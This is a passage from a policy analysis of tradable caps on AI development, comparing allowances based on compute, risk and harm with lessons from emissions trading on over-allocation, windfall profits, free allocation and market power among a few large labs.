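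A compute threshold works as a filter if most of the dangerous models are above it. A tradable cap on compute has a much stricter requirement, that a unit of compute at one company be as dangerous as a unit at another. Researchers disagree even about using compute as a filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one group that supports compute thresholds, another that rejects them and a third that would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

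Compute has also become a less reliable measure of capability. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress more directly by comparing models trained at different dates with similar amounts of compute. It found that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

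These gains gradually loosen a fixed cap, but they also differ between developers, which would cause trouble even within a single year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade for models near the frontier. For tiny models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold. Most of the improvement at large scale came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps more as models get bigger. So a regulator could not correct for efficiency with one conversion factor for every company. Each leading lab also has secret methods, and a lab with better methods would get more capability from an allowance than the lab that sold it.

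An allowance that measures only training compute also leaves out inference. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, which takes more compute but no more training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would normally require 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the developer used enough compute for inference. The EU, US and UK thresholds in Ansari's survey don't count inference, and neither do Christoph's permits, which apply only to training runs.

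*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests one repair, which is to score models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their training and inference compute. This may describe capability better, but it would be a poor unit for allowances because going from 1,000 chips to 2,000 adds as much to the score as going from 100,000 to 200,000. A large lab could therefore buy a small lab's allowances and use them to run far more chips than the small lab gave up.

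Inference matters even more if AI systems do much of the research on their successors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this case with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, progress accelerates on its own only if AI can do a growing share of research tasks and also does more research per unit of compute. Both happen fast enough in 49% of the simulations. That figure may be too high, because the model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. Still, the model suggests that capability could rise faster and faster under a cap that held total compute constant. The result depends most on how quickly efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

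In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and acquires much of its ability for far less compute. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

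Under a compute cap, the first developer of a model would surrender allowances for the large training run, but anyone who copied the model's abilities would need hardly any. The copies may also be hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that people can already run small models on a laptop. If such models became dangerous, governments might have to monitor ordinary computers.

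Counting all the chips in large data centres, whatever they are used for, would close the gap between training and inference. It wouldn't deal with secret efficiency gains or distillation. Compute is therefore a reasonable unit for slowing the whole industry down, but a poor one for keeping danger at a stated level.

Broad risk weights would help, as would a separate limit for each developer that applied no matter how many allowances it bought. Under the Acid Rain Program, plants similarly still had to meet state and local limits on sulphur emissions however many federal allowances they bought, and some of those limits were stricter than the program's own target.

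### Adding up risk

If allowances measured risk directly, efficient methods and extra inference would matter only as far as they made a catastrophe more likely. A regulator would also need a way to add up the risks from different companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the arithmetic. Monthly hazards add up over time, and if they sum to *H*, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 1 − e^(−*H*). This is close to *H* when *H* is small, but falls further below it as *H* grows, because the catastrophe can happen only once.

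In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies each pose a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, so *H* grows by 0.03 every month. After 17 months, *H* is 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe is about 40%. One such company alone would reach about 16% in the same time.

This suggests a better unit than a monthly percentage. An allowance could permit 0.01 of hazard and expire once a company used it, as a sulphur allowance does after covering one ton. A government willing to accept a 40% chance of catastrophe could issue 51 of these allowances for the whole development period. The limit would hold however many companies took part and however long they took, provided that every company's hazard was correctly assessed. (Whether any government should accept 40% is another matter.)

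Adding the companies' hazards together assumes that they fail separately. They might not, since they use similar training methods and might all miss the same flaw. In the extreme case, three companies each have a hazard of 1% a month and would always fail together, so the world's hazard is also 1% a month, not 3%. If one company then buys the others' allowances and raises its own hazard to 3% while the others stop, the number of allowances in use stays the same, but the world's hazard rises from 1% to 3% a month.

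Still, when failures overlap in this way, the true total can't be more than the sum of the companies' hazards. A cap on the sum is therefore cautious, as long as the individual figures are right. The greater danger is that assessors make the same mistake about every company. If they all believe a common safety method works and it doesn't, averaging their estimates won't correct the error.

Risks are also hard to assign to a single company. A careful developer may build a powerful model that a careless rival steals or distills. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such effects would be hard to capture in short-term risk assessments. A correct allowance would have to count some of the risk from the rival's actions against the first developer.

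### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan divides hazard into two kinds, following a distinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use, and it builds up every month at a rate that depends on how capable the model is. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model that nobody yet understands, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes.

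Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month and a planned advance in capability carries a step hazard of 0.30. If the advance takes 18 months, total hazard is 0.48 and the chance of catastrophe is 38%. If it takes 36 months, the step hazard is the same but the accumulated state hazard doubles, so total hazard is 0.66 and the chance is 48%. Slowing down raises the risk in this example because nobody uses the extra time to make the models safer.

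A monthly ceiling can miss this. Leaving state hazard aside, a step with a hazard of 0.06 would break a 1% ceiling if the company took it over two months but comply if the company spread it over six, even though the danger from the step would be the same. With allowances that expire after use, the company would need six either way, plus one for every 0.01 of state hazard. It could save allowances only by making the step safer or by spending fewer months with a dangerous model in use.

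Compute allowances don't fit either kind of hazard very well. Training allowances come closer to fitting step hazard, since developers usually make more capable models through training. But a company could run a dangerous finished model for years without needing more training allowances. Inference allowances would cover that use, but a harmless model would need as many as a dangerous one that used the same amount of computing.

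The main obstacle to risk allowances is that nobody can measure the risk they are meant to limit. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times a ceiling of roughly 1% a month unless researchers learned how to make it safer. They would need to halve that hazard about 5.8 times. If the company devoted all of its compute to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months.

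Those figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan fits the rate to the AI Futures Project's guesses. If safety research were only half as productive, the same 17 months would leave the hazard at about 7.5 times the ceiling. An assessor who assumed the higher rate would record a hazard of about 1% a month for a company whose actual hazard was more than 7%.

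An error that large would outweigh anything the companies saved by trading. Heim and Koessler agree that risk estimates track danger better than compute does, but they find the estimates much harder to produce and exclude them as an initial filter. For now, such estimates seem better suited to sorting developers into a few broad classes, or to refusing permission to a clearly dangerous project, than to being bought and sold in hundredths.

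### Counting harm afterwards

Harm allowances would avoid forecasts, but regulators would still have to estimate the harm. Even in the Acid Rain Program, nobody could identify the 386 people who died because of trading. The number comes from a model of winds, populations and death rates. A regulator counting the harm done by AI would often face the same difficulty, for instance in deciding how much of a rise in fraud was due to one company's system.

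For catastrophes, the count also comes too late, and until one happens, a dangerous company would usually have a clean record. A company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month has an 84% chance of getting through 17 months without one. If the scheme counted only catastrophic harm, that company would not have to surrender any allowances during those months. Three such companies would have a 60% chance of all getting through the same period without a catastrophe, and while they did, the market price of catastrophic harm would be zero.

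## Setting the cap without handing out too many allowances

Once a regulator has chosen a unit, it has to decide how many allowances to issue. All three emissions programs issued too many, at least for a time or to some plants. Economists call this over-allocation, which means issuing more allowances than companies would have needed without the scheme, or so many that the cap barely constrains anyone.

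Spare allowances at the end of a year may mean that the cap was too loose, or that companies cut their emissions to have allowances to sell. To tell the difference, a regulator has to know what companies would have emitted without the scheme, and the companies hold most of that information.

### The EU's pilot phase

Each EU government had to submit a plan by March 2004 for the allowances it would issue from 2005 to 2007. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, describe how ten of them did it. Governments had good figures for national emissions, which they worked out from fuel statistics, but hardly any knew what individual factories and power stations emitted. They had little time and often no legal power to demand the data, so they asked companies to volunteer it. Companies knew that their allowances would depend on their answers. (Denmark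 had fewer problems because it already ran a trading scheme of its own.)

Governments then had to forecast emissions. None wanted a cap far below the forecast, partly because many people believed that most factories could cut carbon dioxide only by producing less. Governments forecast growth separately for each sector, and they added sectors because companies expected growth to differ between products. Britain went from 14 sectors to 52. Hungary negotiated a baseline with each large emitter. The European Commission cut 290 million allowances from the national plans, but some excess remained, especially in Eastern Europe.

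The first results came out in spring 2006, and the price of an allowance fell by more than half in a few days. Companies had received 2,088 million allowances for 2005 and emitted 2,007 million tonnes, leaving a surplus of about 4% (Ellerman and Buchner 2006, *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*). Over 2005 and 2006 together, the surplus was about 3% (Ellerman and Buchner 2008). Countries varied widely. Lithuanian companies needed only about half of their allowances, while British companies emitted 18% more than their allowances covered.

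Ellerman and Buchner judged how much of the surplus was over-allocation by looking at how each country's spare allowances were spread among its sites. Under a tight cap, some sites have allowances left over and others run short. In Lithuania only three of 100 sites ran short, which suggests that the government issued too many allowances. Countries where spare allowances heavily outweighed shortages had a combined surplus of about 100 million, which is roughly the most that could have been over-allocated in 2005.

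Ellerman and Buchner also estimated what companies would have emitted without the scheme. The companies' own figures implied emissions of 2,078 million tonnes in about 2002, and economic growth would have raised this to about 2,150 million by 2005. If so, the cap was 3% below that level, and companies cut 144 million tonnes. But if true emissions in 2002 were 5% lower than companies reported in Western Europe and 12% lower in Eastern Europe, companies would have emitted only about 2,014 million tonnes in 2005 without the scheme. The cap would then have been almost 4% above that level, and companies would have cut almost nothing.

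Ellerman and Buchner think companies probably did not exaggerate that much, and they estimate the true cut at between 50 and 200 million tonnes. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, also found both over-allocation and real cuts. Still, a fairly small error in the companies' data would be enough to determine whether the cap had any effect.

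### RGGI's first cap

RGGI's error was much larger. Its member states began with a cap of 188 million tons a year and lowered it to 165 million for 2012 and 2013, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (2013). But their power plants emitted only 92 million tons in 2012, the U.S. Energy Information Administration reports, so that year's cap was almost 80% above emissions.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2014) attributes the gap between RGGI's cap and actual emissions to the cap's design, the economic downturn and a shift to cleaner fuels. Coal and oil generated 33% of the member states' electricity in 2005 and 10% in 2013. If RGGI reduced emissions in these years, it did so through its auctions and their reserve price, because the cap was too loose to force any cuts.

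The states reviewed the program in 2012 and cut the cap to 91 million tons for 2014. RGGI's *Recommendations Summary* (2013) explains that they chose this figure to match emissions at the time. The cap then fell by 2.5% a year. Companies and traders still held spare allowances from the first five years, so the states temporarily cut the cap further to offset them, according to RGGI's *MM 2014 Annual Report*.

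### Power plants that volunteered

The compulsory part of the Acid Rain Program was less vulnerable to bad forecasts. Congress set the final cap at about half of 1980 emissions and based most plants' allowances on the fuel they had burned in 1985–1987, before the law existed. But to bring in units that could cut sulphur cheaply, the program also let owners volunteer extra generating units for the first phase, from 1995 to 1999. Each received allowances based on its past emissions.

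In *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Montero (1999) compared the 182 units that joined with 438 that could have joined but didn't. Between 1985 and 1993, before joining could have affected them, emissions fell by 29% at the units that joined and rose by 19% at the others. Owners had largely volunteered units that were already emitting less than their allowances would cover. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts mainly the participants who are worst for the party making it.

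Some volunteers did cut emissions, by about 226,000 tons in 1995. But the group also received about 250,000 more allowances than it would have needed if it had cut nothing, and other plants could use these to emit more. Montero estimates that the arrangement left society about $2 million worse off, with a range from a $25 million loss to a $21 million gain. With the US Environmental Protection Agency's much higher estimate of the damage from sulphur, the loss could reach several hundred million dollars.

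Volunteers received too many allowances mainly because cheap low-sulphur coal had spread unexpectedly, reducing emissions since the years on which the allowances were based. After complaints from environmental groups, the government had tried to prevent this by basing each volunteer's allowances on the lowest of four past or permitted emission rates, but it still gave out too many. A harsher formula would also have put off owners who could make cheap cuts. Montero's *Optimal design of a phase-in emissions trading program with voluntary compliance options* finds that a regulator who doesn't know each plant's costs and future emissions has to trade off excess allowances against losing those cheap cuts.

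A voluntary scheme for AI would attract the wrong companies in the same way. Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute last year, mostly on one large training run, and plans to use 40 this year. If it joins and receives 100 allowances, it can sell 60, which lets other companies use 60 more units. A developer that plans to use 300 units stays out. Training runs are large and irregular, so past compute is probably a worse guide to a developer's future needs than past emissions are to a power plant's. The simplest solution is to make the scheme compulsory for every company above a certain size.

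### The EU surplus since 2008

The EU's larger surplus came after the short pilot phase. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) puts it at about 2 billion allowances at the start of the third phase in 2013, roughly one year's cap. Later official counts, which start from 2008, are slightly lower. The figures in the table come from the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) and *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

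| End of year | Unused allowances in circulation (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,750 |
| 2013 (peak) | about 1,950 |
| 2019 | 1,385 |
| 2020 | 1,579 |
| 2024 | 1,148 |
| 2025 | 1,023 |

The surplus rose in 2020 because of the pandemic. Its long decline since 2013 mostly reflects decisions to withhold allowances from auction. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch says in *Shooting blanks* that the EU has deleted more than 3.4 billion allowances, over three times the number now in circulation, and expects oversupply to last until at least 2031. The think tank Sandbag (2026) also counts allowances that the EU holds in reserve or has not yet issued, and puts the total at 2.19 billion at the end of 2025, or about two years of emissions.

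The surplus had several causes. After the financial crisis, factories produced less, and the supply of allowances exceeded emissions in every year from 2009 to 2012. In those years, companies also used about 1.1 billion credits from projects outside the EU in place of allowances. If emissions had been the same without the credits, the surplus at the end of 2012 would have been about 650 million allowances instead of 1.75 billion. Separate policies supporting renewable power and energy efficiency further reduced demand for allowances.

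Bad forecasts contributed to the problem in every case, but for different reasons. In the pilot phase, forecasters relied on company figures that were probably too high. Later forecasters didn't foresee the recession, and those in the United States didn't foresee cheap gas and cheap low-sulphur coal.

Lobbying made all of this worse, though Buchner and colleagues caution against blaming it for everything. It was more dangerous before a government had fixed the national total, because every company gained from a bigger one. Once the total was fixed, a company that exaggerated its needs took allowances from its rivals, who had reason to object.

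### Forecasting compute

Each of these causes has a counterpart in AI. If investors lost confidence, companies would buy fewer chips and the cap would become loose, as the EU's did after 2008. Other policies could also loosen the cap. If several states banned new data centres, for example, companies would need fewer allowances there and could sell the spares to companies elsewhere.

The larger difference is how fast the capped quantity grows. Power-sector emissions change by a few percent a year. If a forecaster expects them to grow by 2% a year and they fall by 1% a year instead, the forecast for the third year will be about 9% too high, enough to cancel most of a 10% cut. In Gan's model of the AI race, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year.

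Suppose a regulator forecasts that companies' use of compute will grow fourfold a year, and sets a cap for three years ahead at 20% below the forecast. Starting from one unit of compute, the forecast is 64 units and the cap is 51.2. If compute grows only threefold a year, companies use 27 units, so the cap is nearly twice what they use and has no effect. Growth would have to exceed about 3.7-fold a year for the cap to limit them. Even a cap at half the forecast would be 19% above actual use.

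Forecasting too little growth causes an equally large error. If the regulator forecasts threefold growth, the cap is 21.6 units. If companies then want to grow fourfold, they will want 64 units and have to give up about two thirds of them. A government might welcome such a deep cut, but it would not have chosen it, and companies would probably demand a looser cap.

Forecasts are more reliable over shorter periods. The table shows what happens if the regulator makes the same mistakes about growth but sets the cap closer to when it applies.

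| Time between setting the cap and applying it | Fourfold growth forecast, threefold occurs: cap compared with actual use | Threefold growth forecast, fourfold wanted: cut that companies must make |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% below | 31% |
| 1 year | 7% above | 40% |
| 2 years | 42% above | 55% |
| 3 years | 90% above | 66% |

With six months' notice, the cap still has some effect even after a bad forecast.

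Letting companies bank unused allowances makes errors in longer forecasts worse. Suppose the regulator sets each of the three annual caps 20% below a forecast of fourfold growth a year, and compute again grows only threefold. By the end, companies will have saved about 28 allowances, slightly more than they used in the whole third year. The EU took about five years to build a surplus that large in proportion to its market. An AI company could also use its saved allowances on one enormous training run, so unused compute allowances should probably expire.

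### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

A regulator could avoid forecasts by fixing total compute at today's level, but the efficiency gains described earlier would loosen the cap. Even at the lowest rate in *The Closing Window*, threefold a year, a developer could after three years use one unit of compute for work that would have taken 27 at the start.

To keep capability from rising, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would have to cut the cap by 90%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a lower long-run estimate for models near the frontier, a little over twofold a year, but the regulator would still have to cut the cap by more than half annually.

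A fixed cap would still slow AI down a great deal. If compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year while methods improved threefold, the two together would multiply what developers could do by 1,728 in three years, compared with 27 if compute were fixed. The real gap may be larger, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods, or smaller, because companies short of compute will look harder for ways to save it.

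Experience with emissions trading suggests that AI companies would find ways to use less compute if it were capped. Buchner and colleagues observe that companies in the American programs discovered unexpected ways to cut emissions once pollution had a price. This helps with pollution, because a ton that a plant doesn't emit does no damage. But if an AI company learns to train the same model with a third of the compute, the model is just as dangerous and the company has enough allowances left to train two more. The kind of innovation that made emissions caps cheaper than expected would therefore weaken a compute cap.

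A regulator could lower the cap each year by the estimated improvement in methods, but nobody agrees on the rate. Auditors could estimate it by checking how much compute each company now needs to match a model it trained a year earlier. Companies would have an incentive to report small improvements, and the answer would depend on which model and tests the auditors chose. Even a rough correction would still be better than none, because ignoring the improvement amounts to assuming it is zero.

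### Who holds the forecasts

AI companies know how many chips they have ordered and how they plan to use them. A government starting a cap today would know far less, as EU governments did in 2004. It would also have fewer companies to compare. One exaggerated claim makes little difference to a total across thousands of factories, but if five companies account for most of the compute, one company's plans can change the whole forecast.

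A few companies with very large data centres are easier to measure than the EU's 12,000 industrial sites. Buchner and colleagues found that small sites caused much of the EU's data problem for little benefit, since in Britain 80% of the sites produced only 6% of the emissions. A government could also check companies' claims against chip sales and electricity use. The audited compute reports that Lifland proposes would supply most of what a regulator needs, if they began before the cap. RGGI's second cap and Denmark's experience suggest that measuring first is worth the delay.

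Companies could still inflate a measured baseline. This is easier for an AI company, which can run pointless calculations on idle chips, than for a factory, which has to burn more fuel. The Acid Rain Program dealt with this by basing allowances on years before the law was passed. An AI regulator should do the same, but it can't go back very far. If compute grows fourfold a year, a company's use three years ago was less than 2% of its use today. The best baseline is probably the last few months before the government announces the scheme, which is another reason to start collecting data early.

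Short periods also have a drawback, because companies plan data centres years in advance and want to know what they will be allowed to run. The regulator could publish a path for the cap over several years and promise never to exceed it, while keeping the right to lower the cap every six months if companies used less than expected. It should also issue allowances sparingly at first, because issuing more later is much easier than taking back allowances that companies already own.

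Correcting the cap by hand would be too slow. RGGI took five years to correct its cap, and the EU's permanent mechanism for removing surplus allowances started only in 2019, a decade after the surplus began to grow. If compute tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold in five years. An automatic rule could lower the next cap whenever companies used less than, say, 90% of their allowances.

The Commission's 2014 assessment compared rules of this kind and found that responding to the surplus itself was better than responding to economic growth. A rule tied to growth would have missed the effects of renewable energy policies and foreign credits. The same applies to AI, where a regulator can't list in advance everything that might reduce the demand for compute. The rule should also use percentages of the cap rather than fixed numbers. The EU's rule removes allowances when the surplus exceeds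 833 million, which Carbon Market Watch calculates was 60% of the cap in 2024 but will be 112% in 2031. In AI, a fixed number could be outdated within months.

An automatic rule that lowers the cap when use falls gives companies a reason to use allowances they don't need, to keep the next cap high. This matters more when there are only a few large companies, because each one noticeably affects total use. Auditors would have to look for wasted computing, and the rule should probably leave a margin so that a small drop in use doesn't trigger a cut.

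All of this assumes that the cap is meant to force companies below the level they would otherwise reach. A cap on carbon dioxide has that purpose because every tonne adds to the damage. An AI cap could instead be meant to stop companies from passing a level that the government considers dangerous. If they stay below that level anyway, the cap has not failed, just as a speed limit has not failed on a day when everyone drives slowly. The government would not need to forecast demand to set such a cap, but it would still have to know which level is dangerous and lower the cap as methods improved.

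Risk allowances wouldn't need that correction, but companies could gain from having their baseline risk overestimated. Suppose a government set the total at 20% below companies' current risk. Each company would benefit from a high estimate of its own risk before the scheme began, because that would raise the total, but would want a low estimate afterwards so that it needed fewer allowances. A company might hesitate to tell the public that its work was very dangerous, but it could keep quiet while assessors overestimated the risk. The government would do better to decide how much risk it is willing to accept and issue allowances for that amount, regardless of the current level.

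## Distributing allowances among a few rival firms

After setting the total, a regulator has to decide who gets the allowances. In the earlier example of two power plants, this decision changed who paid but not who cut emissions. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* calls this the independence property. It fails if a company can earn more allowances by producing more, or if a few companies are big enough to move the price. A scheme for AI developers could easily have both problems.

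The simplest way to give allowances away is by past use, which economists call grandfathering. A factory that emitted 100 tonnes a year before the scheme might receive 90 allowances a year afterwards, however much it goes on to produce. A regulator can instead give companies a standard number of allowances for every tonne of steel or other product they make, or it can auction the allowances.

| | Free, by past use | Free, by current output | Auction |
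|---|---|---|---|
| If a company produces more | It uses up allowances it could have sold | It uses up allowances but also receives more | It has to buy more allowances |
| Who gains the value of the allowances | Existing companies | Companies that produce and, through lower prices, their customers | The government |
| Position of a newcomer | Must buy from existing companies unless the regulator sets some aside | Receives allowances once it produces | Buys on the same terms as everyone else |

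### Windfall profits in the EU

Free allowances still raise prices. A power company that burns coal uses up allowances it could have sold, so it counts them as a cost even if it paid nothing for them. *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) illustrates this with an allowance price of €20 a tonne. A coal-fired station emits about 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so its costs rise by €17 per megawatt-hour. A gas-fired station emits about 0.48 tonnes, so its costs rise by €9.60.

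The most expensive station running in a given hour sets the electricity price for every station. If it burns coal, the cost of allowances raises the price by €17. A coal station with free allowances keeps the whole €17, and a gas station gains €7.40 even if it bought all its allowances. If a gas station sets the price instead, a coal station that bought its allowances loses €7.40. Free allowances for about 44% of its emissions would cover that loss, and any more would be extra profit.

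EU governments gave power companies about 60% of the 2.2 billion allowances they issued each year in the pilot phase, nearly all of them free. Sijm and colleagues estimate that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60% to 100% of the carbon cost to electricity prices in 2005. They assume that only fuel and carbon costs moved those prices. That assumption fits the first half of the year better than the second, when German prices kept rising although carbon costs had levelled off, so the top of the range may be too high.

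Manufacturers had told EU lawmakers that paying for allowances would make them uncompetitive, yet many seem to have charged customers for the cost of allowances they received for free. The consultancy CE Delft (2021) found that this was the largest source of their extra profits from the scheme. Carbon Market Watch's *Europe’s industry polluters make €50 billion in carbon market windfall profits* (2021) gives CE Delft's total for all the extra profits as up to €50 billion between 2008 and 2019, across 18 EU countries and the United Kingdom.

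RGGI's auctions largely avoided this. Power companies there had the same reason to raise their prices, but the states collected the money.

### Paying companies to stay

The EU's main argument for continuing to give manufacturers free allowances was that they might otherwise move abroad. Martin, Muûls and colleagues interviewed managers at 761 manufacturers in six countries to find out how many allowances were needed to prevent this (*Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, 2013). They asked whether carbon prices would force the company to move production or close, and how the answer would change if it received free allowances for 80% of its emissions. Without telling the managers, interviewers scored the answers from 1 (no effect) to 5 (closure), with 3 meaning a loss of at least 10% of production or jobs. Companies in the EU scheme averaged 2.14.

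Free allowances should go to the companies whose decisions they would change, which are not necessarily the companies most likely to leave. Some will leave whatever they receive, and many will stay with nothing. Most managers said free allowances would not affect their decision. Martin and colleagues calculated the effect of giving allowances first to the companies where they would most reduce expected job losses. Allocated this way, free allowances for 14.3% of emissions would have protected jobs as well as free allowances for all emissions, given out according to past use. The rules that started in 2013 gave free allowances for 52.3% of emissions, but 1.6% would have protected jobs equally well. Matching the two schemes' protection against emissions moving abroad would have taken more, 24.5% and 13.0% respectively.

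These figures depend on what managers said they would do and on how the researchers converted scores into probabilities (a score of 3 became a 10% chance of relocating). But even at the cautious end of the statistical range, 7% would have been enough to match the 2013 rules' effect on jobs. In another version of the study, Martin and colleagues estimated the overpayment at about €6.7 billion a year.

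A government couldn't allocate allowances by repeating the interviews, because managers would exaggerate once money depended on their answers. A rule based only on past emissions and number of employees would still have reduced the share of jobs at risk from 6.9% to 4.6%, without issuing any more free allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi propose free allowances to keep AI companies from relocating, which is also why the EU gives them. They may be right that some companies would otherwise leave, but that doesn't justify free allowances for all of them. With only a handful of companies, a regulator could examine each one's claim separately, but each would also be important enough to bargain hard.

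Another EU rule would be dangerous to copy. Plants that closed lost their free allowances, and from 2013 a plant whose production fell by half lost half of its allowances. The rule was meant to keep factories open. A similar rule for AI would penalize a lab for pausing a project that had started to look unsafe.

### A formula that rewards computing

Giving companies allowances based on their current output reduces their windfalls, but it also weakens their reason to produce less. Sijm and colleagues noticed a mild version of this in the EU, where power companies that expected their current output to count towards future allowances had a reason to produce more.

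The effect is much stronger in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, where a company's allowances rise in proportion to its own computing. But their proof that companies would compute less assumes that each company's allocation is fixed. They do not work out what happens when the allocation grows, but the answer follows from their equations.

Let *B* be their benchmark for power per FLOP, *C* the assistance factor and *E* the power the company uses per FLOP. As before, each FLOP costs *a* to run, and allowances trade at a price of *b* per FLOP. Running one more FLOP uses up allowances worth *b*, but under the formula the company also receives new ones worth *b* × *BC*/*E*. Its effective cost per FLOP is therefore *a* + *b*(1 − *BC*/*E*), compared with *a* + *b* in Bornstein and Bedi's model. Its best amount of computing is (*k*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *BC*/*E*)))^(1/(*k*+1)).

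The table shows the results for *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01.

| | Effective cost per FLOP | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0.0100 | 10.0 |
| Fixed allocation, as in the proof | 0.0200 | 7.1 |
| Formula, inefficient company (*BC*/*E* = 0.8) | 0.0120 | 9.1 |
| Formula, company at the benchmark (*BC*/*E* = 1) | 0.0100 | 10.0 |
| Formula, efficient company (*BC*/*E* = 1.25) | 0.0075 | 11.5 |

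A company that uses 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark would compute 15% more than it would without the scheme. If *BC*/*E* rose above 2 in this example, perhaps because of a generous assistance factor, the effective cost would be negative, and the company could make money by running pointless calculations.

The scheme would still reward efficiency, but it wouldn't cap computing. Suppose two companies do the same amount of computing, one at 20% below the benchmark and the other at 20% above it. The first has as many spare allowances as the second needs. If both double their computing, the surplus and the shortage also double, so the market still balances. The formula limits average power per FLOP, but total power can grow without limit.

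Basing allowances on earlier years weakens the effect. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU uses a two-year rolling average. Under such a rule, one more FLOP today would earn half the extra allowances in each of the next two years. If the allowance price stayed the same and the efficient company discounted future income by 10% a year, it would compute about 10.5, still slightly more than without the scheme. At a discount rate of 30%, it would compute 9.3.

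A lag would also cause a new problem, because AI grows much faster than steel. If a company's computing use grew fourfold each year, its average over the previous two years would be only about 16% of its current use. The scheme would then have a real annual cap, but probably one far tighter than Bornstein and Bedi intend. EU rules from 2013 avoid rewarding extra production by basing free allowances on output from a fixed period before the trading phase began. A compute scheme with free allowances should do the same.

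### Markets with a few large traders

Even a fixed allocation can distort the market if one company is large enough to influence the price. Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) was the first formal analysis of this problem. In its model, one large company trades with many small ones that take the price as given.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator issues 100 compute allowances, and that one large lab and a group of small labs have equally good uses for them. The first allowance is worth almost $100 million to each side, and each further allowance is worth $1 million less. In a competitive market, each side would end up with 50 allowances, at a price of $50 million each.

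If the large lab receives all 100 allowances, it profits most by selling only 33, because holding back the rest keeps the price at about $67 million. It uses the other 67 itself, although the last of them is worth only $33 million to it. If the small labs receive all 100, the large lab buys only 33, which keeps the price down to $33 million. In both cases, about 4% of the total value of the compute is lost. The distortion disappears only if the large lab starts with exactly 50, and to work out that number, a regulator would have to know what compute is worth to every lab.

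Banking changes the result because, as Montero (2009) explains in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, a large buyer struggles to hold down the price if others can save their allowances and wait for it to recover. A large seller can spread its sales over time and gains more power. In his example, giving one company the whole initial stock raised the opening price by 55% and the total cost of compliance by 28%. The cost rose by only 7% when that company received none. If compute allowances expired each year to prevent a surplus from building up, large buyers would regain some of their power.

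There is little sign that market power did much damage in the big emissions programs. Four companies received 43% of the sulphur allowances for 1995–1999, but Montero reports that two studies found no indication of market power. He cautions that neither compared prices directly with companies' costs. Martin and colleagues matched 9,061 sites in the EU scheme to 5,037 firms, so even the largest power companies had many possible trading partners.

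AI looks more like some small pollution markets. Bornstein and Bedi call the market for the most advanced AI an oligopoly, and only five AI developers joined the White House accord. A few paper mills and wastewater plants on the Fox River in Wisconsin could trade the right to pollute the water, but there is a record of only one trade in the early 1980s, despite large expected savings. In a model by Malueg and Yates that Montero reviews, large buyers understate what allowances are worth to them and large sellers overstate it, so too few trades happen. The problem shrinks as the number of companies grows. But Montero thinks economists can't predict much with confidence when every trader is large.

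### Buying allowances to shut out rivals

A company may also want allowances because its competitors need them. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) extended Hahn's analysis to a large company that sells the same product as the smaller ones. By buying more allowances than it needs, or refusing to sell spare ones, the large company can raise its rivals' costs and so charge more for its own product.

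Suppose an established AI lab would earn $10 billion a year on its own, while two competing labs would earn $3 billion each. A newcomer will pay at most $3 billion a year for the allowances it needs to enter the market. The established lab would lose $7 billion a year if the newcomer entered, so it will pay up to that much to keep the newcomer from getting the allowances, even if it never uses them. With several established labs, each might hope that another would pay, which gives the newcomer a better chance.

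Montero doubts that this motive changes trading much in pollution markets. When he added a shared product market to Hahn's model, the large company also produced less, which left it with more allowances to spare. In his example, the two effects cancelled out and the company traded as many allowances as before. He did find a case of real abuse in the literature, in southern California's market for nitrogen oxide allowances, but it worked differently. Kolstad and Wolak concluded that electricity generators there used expensive allowances to justify higher bids in the power market in 2000 and 2001.

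In Montero's example, a company that falls behind loses only some sales. If the first lab to build a much more capable system wins most of the market, keeping compute from a rival is worth far more. The danger of hoarding is that the lab left in the market may not be a careful one. Hoarding is not dangerous in itself, since nobody trains a model with an unused allowance.

### What rival labs would be bidding for

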